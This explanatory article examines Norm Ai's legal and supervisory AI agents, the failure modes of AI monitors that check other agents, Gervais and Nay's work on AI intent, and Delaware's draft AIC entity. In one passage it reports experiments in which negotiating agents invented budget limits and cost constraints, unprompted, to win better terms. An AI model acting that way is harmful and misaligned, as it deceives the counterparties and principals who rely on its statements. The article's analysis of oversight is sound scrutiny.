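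Norm Law agrees on a price for each deal in advance, often based on what the client paid for similar work before. A fixed price removes the incentive that hourly billing gives a firm to take longer, but it also means the firm earns more if its lawyers spend less time on review. Nay said that a licensed attorney signs off on everything before it goes out, but this protects a client only if the attorney reads the work carefully. Neither he nor Schmidtberger gave a figure for how often reviewers correct the agents.

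The pricing limits what the firm accepts. For now it turns down work whose scope is hard to predict, and it doesn't build agents for "bet-the-company" matters, in which a client's survival may be at stake. It concentrates on real estate, investment funds, private equity, venture capital and SEC regulation. Nay declined to tell Bloomberg Law how many clients it had. In the podcast interview he named two, Blackstone and Coatue, both investors in Norm Ai.

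Norm Law also moves the business away from Nay's original emphasis on public law. In Bloomberg Law's *Norm AI Raised $11.1 Million With Aim to Aid Compliance Chiefs* (2024), he said he wanted to focus on public law instead of contracts because only public law could embed society's values in AI. Norm Law's agents now work largely on private deals for investment firms, so they mostly learn what a particular client wants. Nay had warned in his earlier research against making progress on that task alone.

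### Agents that check other agents

Norm Ai's main link to alignment is a product that checks other companies' AI agents. Nay had planned this product from the beginning. Norm Ai (2025) presented the company's work as a way to carry out the plan he set out in his 2025 white paper.

Norm Ai's product page, *Supervisory AI*, lists four ways a supervisory agent can respond to another agent's output. If a bank's chatbot were about to tell a customer to move all her savings into one fund, the supervisory agent could halt the message, modify it, add a required disclosure, or verify a statement against official sources. In each case it would record its reasons, so that the bank could later show a regulator what had happened. The software can also review past conversations.

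Other people's designs also have a place for such a check. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a "legal interlock" that tests an agent's planned action, before it happens, against the terms the parties have agreed. An evaluator like Norm Ai's could test the action against regulations at the same point.

This kind of checking could prevent harm, but it is different from giving an AI system good values. If the bank's chatbot tends to favour whichever fund earns the bank most, blocking its worst messages doesn't remove that tendency, and the chatbot would still act on it wherever nobody had installed a supervisor. The supervisory agent needs to understand law, as Nay proposed in Law Informs Code, but its effect on the chatbot is closer to enforcement, which he had distinguished as Law Governs Code.

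The rules are also much narrower than "society's values", since Norm Ai has concentrated on financial regulation. Some of the rules its agents enforce come from contracts and companies' internal policies, which no legislature has approved.

The two agents may also make the same mistakes. If a chatbot sends a million messages a day and 2% of them break a rule, a supervisor that misses a tenth of the violations would let 2,000 through. But if both agents rely on similar language models, the supervisor may fail to catch the errors the chatbot tends to make. If it missed half of the violations, 10,000 would get through. Narrow questions and guidance from lawyers should reduce this overlap, but only testing could show by how much.

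If the supervisor wrongly flagged 1% of the lawful messages, that would also add 9,800 flags a day, far too many for a small compliance team to examine one by one. At Norm Law, a lawyer can read each document before it leaves. Nay's argument for supervisory agents is that people can't keep up with business agents this way, so humans would supervise at the highest level and automation would do most of the checking below. Vanderbilt Law School's *AI Agents and the Law* reports that he hopes some agents will eventually need no human review. Human review is therefore hardest for the supervisory agents, the product with the strongest claim to help with alignment. Artificial Lawyer's *Norm Ai Bags $48m To Police Your AI Agents* (2025) raised the same problem with the old Latin question of who will guard the guards.

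Norm Ai has published no accuracy figures for its Regulatory AI agents or its supervisory product. It describes their judgements as "highly reliable", but a buyer would need to know how many violations they miss and how many lawful actions they flag. The *Benchmarking* page of Legal AGI Lab, Norm Ai's research arm, lists academic work such as LegalBench and Nay's tax study, which tested general language models, not the company's products. Nay told the podcast that much of the lab's newer benchmarking is "proprietary".

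Harvey, a competitor in legal AI, has been more open about testing. In May 2026 it released a public benchmark for agents that do complex legal work. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports early scores for leading AI models. Outsiders can inspect and reuse the test, though the scores don't show how well Harvey's own service performs for clients.

### The case for doing this as a business

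Nay argues that commercial use funds the research and puts it to a demanding test. When Norm Ai raised $48 million in 2025, he said the investment would speed up its research and development. He later wrote that the people who test the agents also use them on live legal work, which provides feedback that "pure tech companies lack". Since Norm Ai powers a law firm, it can also measure the quality, volume and cost of the work directly.

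This is a good argument for better legal software. A lawyer who has to sign a contract will notice faults that a laboratory test might miss, and the company can correct the agent before the next deal. The argument is weaker for alignment. Lawyers can't report errors they fail to notice, and a well-drafted contract is little evidence that a supervisory agent could catch another company's AI breaking the law. Outsiders also learn little from the feedback while the company keeps the results private.

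In his founder's note in *About Norm*, Nay has since described a plan to expand Norm Ai beyond law by building AI-native firms in related professional services and connecting them through the same technology. He writes that badly coordinated agents could "wreak havoc" outside the firms that use them, and that human experts should supervise the agents' output. He does not mention law as a source of values for AI.

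## What has Nay proposed about the legal status of AI agents?

Nay's alignment papers set aside Law Governs Code, the project of enforcing law on AI, but in 2023 he began working on that too. He started with a short essay in *Science*, written with Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt. In *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, Gervais and Nay (2023) considered what should happen if an AI agent ran a company with no human in charge. "Interspecific" means "between species", since AI would join humans as a new kind of legal subject.

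The most likely vehicle is the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, don't normally have to pay its debts. An LLC can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its members can also arrange its management almost however they like in an operating agreement. The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed a way to use this freedom in 2014 and defended it in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019):

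1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program and its hardware to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The program controls a legal person without being one itself. Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic on the law, objected that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member left. Bayern replied that the founder could instead create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. He added that the method has to work in only one state, because other states generally respect the internal arrangements of a company formed elsewhere.

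Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's reading of the law and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argued that companies without human controllers would have their greatest advantage in crime and terrorism. He also expected states to do little about such companies, because states compete for registrations.

Gervais and Nay were more hopeful. They argued that giving AI a legal form, instead of trying to ban powerful AI, would create a defined entity to sue. They also recommended embedding law in AI agents and training AI "compliance agents", which is close to what Norm Ai now sells. But suing an entity is useful only if it has money, and an LLC with no members has nobody to add funds when it runs short.

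### Intent without a mind

Many legal claims depend on what somebody intended, but an AI agent may do something nobody intended. In *The Phantom Agent*, a Stanford white paper from May 2026, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts can handle this because they already infer intent from conduct. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, the court enforced the written sale of a farm even though the seller said he had been joking, because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Courts also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds.

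Gervais and Nay propose that courts treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without treating the agent as conscious or a person. Courts would consider how independently it acted, whether it kept pursuing a goal, whether it led people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was. The same conduct might count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial. Responsibility would stay with the people and companies behind the AI. Gervais and Nay reject legal personhood for AI agents partly because it could help those people and companies shift blame to a machine.

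Suppose a retailer tells an AI agent to negotiate the best available terms with a software supplier, and the agent signs a licence for $400,000, twice what the retailer expected. US statutes already recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" without human review. The retailer chose to give the agent this discretion, and the supplier reasonably believed the agent could sign, so the retailer has to pay. The result would probably be different if the retailer had told the supplier that the agent could spend no more than $200,000.

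The paper's main example of harm is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool and that its output was protected speech. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let the case continue. Gervais and Nay emphasise that the court could focus on the company's design choices and the foreseeable risks without asking whether the chatbot had a mind. Under their approach, the developer pays if the plaintiff proves that its design caused the harm.

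Some of the paper's footnotes overstate the ruling. They describe the court as "finding" that the design foreseeably made minors emotionally dependent, but at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Even a clear finding of liability doesn't guarantee payment. Character Technologies was in bankruptcy by October 2026, according to State of Delaware News' *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026), and people with claims against a bankrupt company may recover only part of what it owes them. Gervais and Nay suggest mandatory insurance or shared compensation funds for harms of this kind.

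They also report two experiments on whether AI agents behave in ways that courts associate with intent. In the first, an agent had to build a web server while the test environment created problems such as missing software and corrupted settings. Over 50 trials, the agent often changed its method but never its goal, even when it gave up. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and always reached agreement. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints to get better terms, without being told to.

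The negotiation result matters more for liability than the server test, because a company that knows its agents make things up can't easily call the next false statement unforeseeable. The server test shows only that an agent stuck to a goal it was given, on one kind of task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built and ran both experiments and did the preliminary evaluation "with minimal human steering", so an AI system helped judge whether AI behaviour looked purposeful.

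In a 2024 essay, *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the opposite premise, arguing that AI programs lack intentions but still create risks. They would therefore use objective standards, which either ascribe an intention to an actor regardless of its internal state or assess whether its conduct was reasonable.

In a case like *Garcia*, both approaches focus on the developer and its precautions. They could differ on fraud, where a plaintiff usually has to prove a deliberate lie. Gervais and Nay would look for signs of purpose in how the agent behaved. Under a reasonableness test, a court would ask whether the company had done enough to prevent false statements. This test is easier to apply because the court doesn't have to interpret the agent's behaviour, but it makes fraud harder to distinguish from carelessness.

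### The intentionality scores

Norm Ai has tried to measure these signs of purpose. The first research topic of its Legal AGI Lab is *AI Agents are Becoming Intentional*, and Nay published some results in April 2026 in *AI agents are becoming "intentional" from a legal perspective*. Nay (2026) reported that the average "intentionality score" of Anthropic's models had risen from 7.39 for Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to 9.48 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

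"Domain experts" gave the scores, presumably out of 10, for autonomy, persistence toward a goal, signals that invite reliance or express agreement, and how far the agent departed from its initial prompt while still pursuing an understandable aim. In his post, Nay doesn't list the test items or say how many experts there were, whether they worked for Norm Ai, or how often they agreed. *The Phantom Agent*, published the following month, doesn't include the scores.

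At most, the scores show that these experts saw more signs of purpose in the newer model. The comparison also doesn't separate age from size, because Haiku was the smallest model in its family and Opus 4.6 was one of Anthropic's most capable. Because a small model from 2024 already scored 7.39, the test leaves little room to tell stronger models apart.

The scores can't show that a model has intentions or that a court would treat its conduct as intentional. According to the paper, that depends on the legal claim and the setting, so no single average could determine it.

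### Delaware's company for AI agents

Delaware is the legal home of more than 2 million companies, whose taxes and fees supply about a third of the state's revenue. In July 2025 its governor signed *HJR 7* (2025), a Delaware General Assembly resolution ordering a plan for a "regulatory sandbox" for AI agents. A sandbox lets companies test something new under supervision, and may exempt them from some rules. A draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), followed in June 2026. On 14 July, Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, presented the plan in a *Fortune* op-ed, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026).

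An artificial intelligence company (AIC) would be a legal entity whose daily affairs an AI agent manages. These are the main terms of the draft:

| Feature | Terms |
|---|---|
| Owner | A single member, which must be a Delaware entity to join the sandbox |
| Records | The agent documents every action in a signed record |
| Capital | Cash at least equal to a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and assets greater than all liabilities plus that minimum |
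| Customers | Organisations only, after a warning that the AIC is a temporary test without the state's endorsement |
| Admission | A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice |
| Suspension | The Secretary of State can suspend or expel a participant and order its AIC dissolved |
| Duration | Up to 24 months for each test and 30 months for the sandbox |

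The member would not normally be liable for the AIC's debts. The member could lose this protection if the AIC had too little capital when the agent acted, or if the member used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The member would also be liable for letting the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

These terms would rule out both of Bayern's methods, since an AIC without a member has to dissolve and one AIC can't be the member of another. But the bill wouldn't change the rules for ordinary LLCs, so anyone who wanted a company with no owner could still try to create one that way. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that if the United States doesn't offer AI-run businesses a legal form, they will move offshore or onto anonymous networks. Offering one may attract companies that want legal certainty, but the criminals LoPucki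 had in mind are unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General.

Under the draft, an AI agent is presumed to have intended its actions and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would foresee. This presumption is close to the objective standards of Ayres and Balkin. It makes the intentionality scores irrelevant, because it applies equally to a model that scores 7.39 and one that scores 9.48.

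The AIC's liability rules are in tension with *The Phantom Agent*, which appeared seven weeks before the op-ed. The paper relies on agency law, the rules that make people and companies answerable for those who act on their behalf, to hold companies responsible for the AI agents they deploy. In an AIC, the agent acts for the AIC. The draft bill blocks claims against the member that rest only on agency law if the AIC had enough capital at the time. Anyone harmed could still sue the member for its own misconduct.

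Nay's earlier research has little visible influence on the AI manager's duties. He had used fiduciary duty as his main example of what AI should learn from law, but the draft expressly gives fiduciary duties only to the member. The agent must follow the operating agreement and the Act, though general agency law might also require it to be loyal. The draft does not require a developer to train or test the agent on the law.

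### When an AIC can't pay

Suppose the Secretary of State sets the minimum capital at $250,000, and a company called Alder puts $400,000 in cash into an AIC that manages data for other businesses. The AIC has no debts and meets the capital test. Its agent then deletes a client's records, and a court awards the client $1 million. The AIC can pay only $400,000 of the award, so $600,000 remains.

On one reading of the draft, the client bears that loss. The AIC had enough capital when the agent deleted the records, and Alder did nothing fraudulent or outside the AIC's purpose, so Alder owes nothing more.

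But the draft requires a member to contribute enough to keep its AIC adequately capitalised, and it lets creditors enforce this duty. Once the AIC owes $1 million, it needs more than $1.25 million in assets, so Alder would have to add over $850,000. The client would then get the full award, and limited liability would not have saved Alder any money.

A court would have to reconcile these provisions, perhaps by deciding that the duty to add capital ends if Alder dissolves the AIC. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield would be the incentive to take part, so he probably didn't intend the second reading. Insurance could cover some of the gap, and the draft allows but doesn't require an AIC to buy it for itself or its member. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC as a new challenge for insurers that cover directors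 and officers.

The draft is less clear about which contracts bind the AIC. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, objects that a court can't determine from the agent's statutory duties whether a particular contract is binding. General agency law would probably govern that question, since the draft makes the manager an agent of the AIC. A court could then ask, as in the retailer's case, whether the other side reasonably believed that the AI had authority to sign.

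### A rival design

Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose a similar entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. They start from the problem of working out which AI did what, which is hard because copies of a model can work in parallel and developers can change or replace a model. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), they distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's action to a human owner, from "thick" identity, which requires a lasting AI actor with coherent goals, so that the threat of liability can influence what it does.

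The AIC provides thin identity through its registered member and signed records, but it has no real equivalent of thick identity, because the member can retrain or replace the agent. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop by itself in an A-corp. The company would own the resources its AIs need, so the AIs would share control only with other AIs that had the same goals, and the company as a whole would respond rationally to the risk of losing money.

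This assumes much more about how AI systems will behave. The AIC depends mainly on its member caring about losing money, which is a safer assumption about a business. But if the member can lose only the capital it has put in, it has much less incentive to prevent losses beyond that amount.

### Status and criticism

As of 19 November 2026, the bill was still a draft and had not yet been introduced in the legislature, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). State legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it would need a three-fifths majority in both chambers. On 26 October, James Comer, chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (TechSpot, 2026).

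Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership that is developing the framework for companies to use AICs. Sandbox participants would have to keep detailed records and obey every law they weren't exempt from, so they would be natural customers for Norm Ai's supervisory agents, although the draft doesn't require anyone to buy from the company. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Delaware AIC* that the op-ed was written by the official who would run the programme and the founder of the company building it. Delaware also has a financial interest. Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI Commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", and LoPucki was worried by this kind of motive.

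These interests make outside scrutiny more important, but the draft would limit it. The op-ed promises a test "in daylight", yet Quinn notes that many records submitted to regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Nobody could appeal the committee's decisions to admit or reject applicants. The committee would have to publish a final report, but could wait up to six months after the last test ends. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment, and the sandbox could run until then, so legislators might have to decide whether to extend the Act before they see the report.
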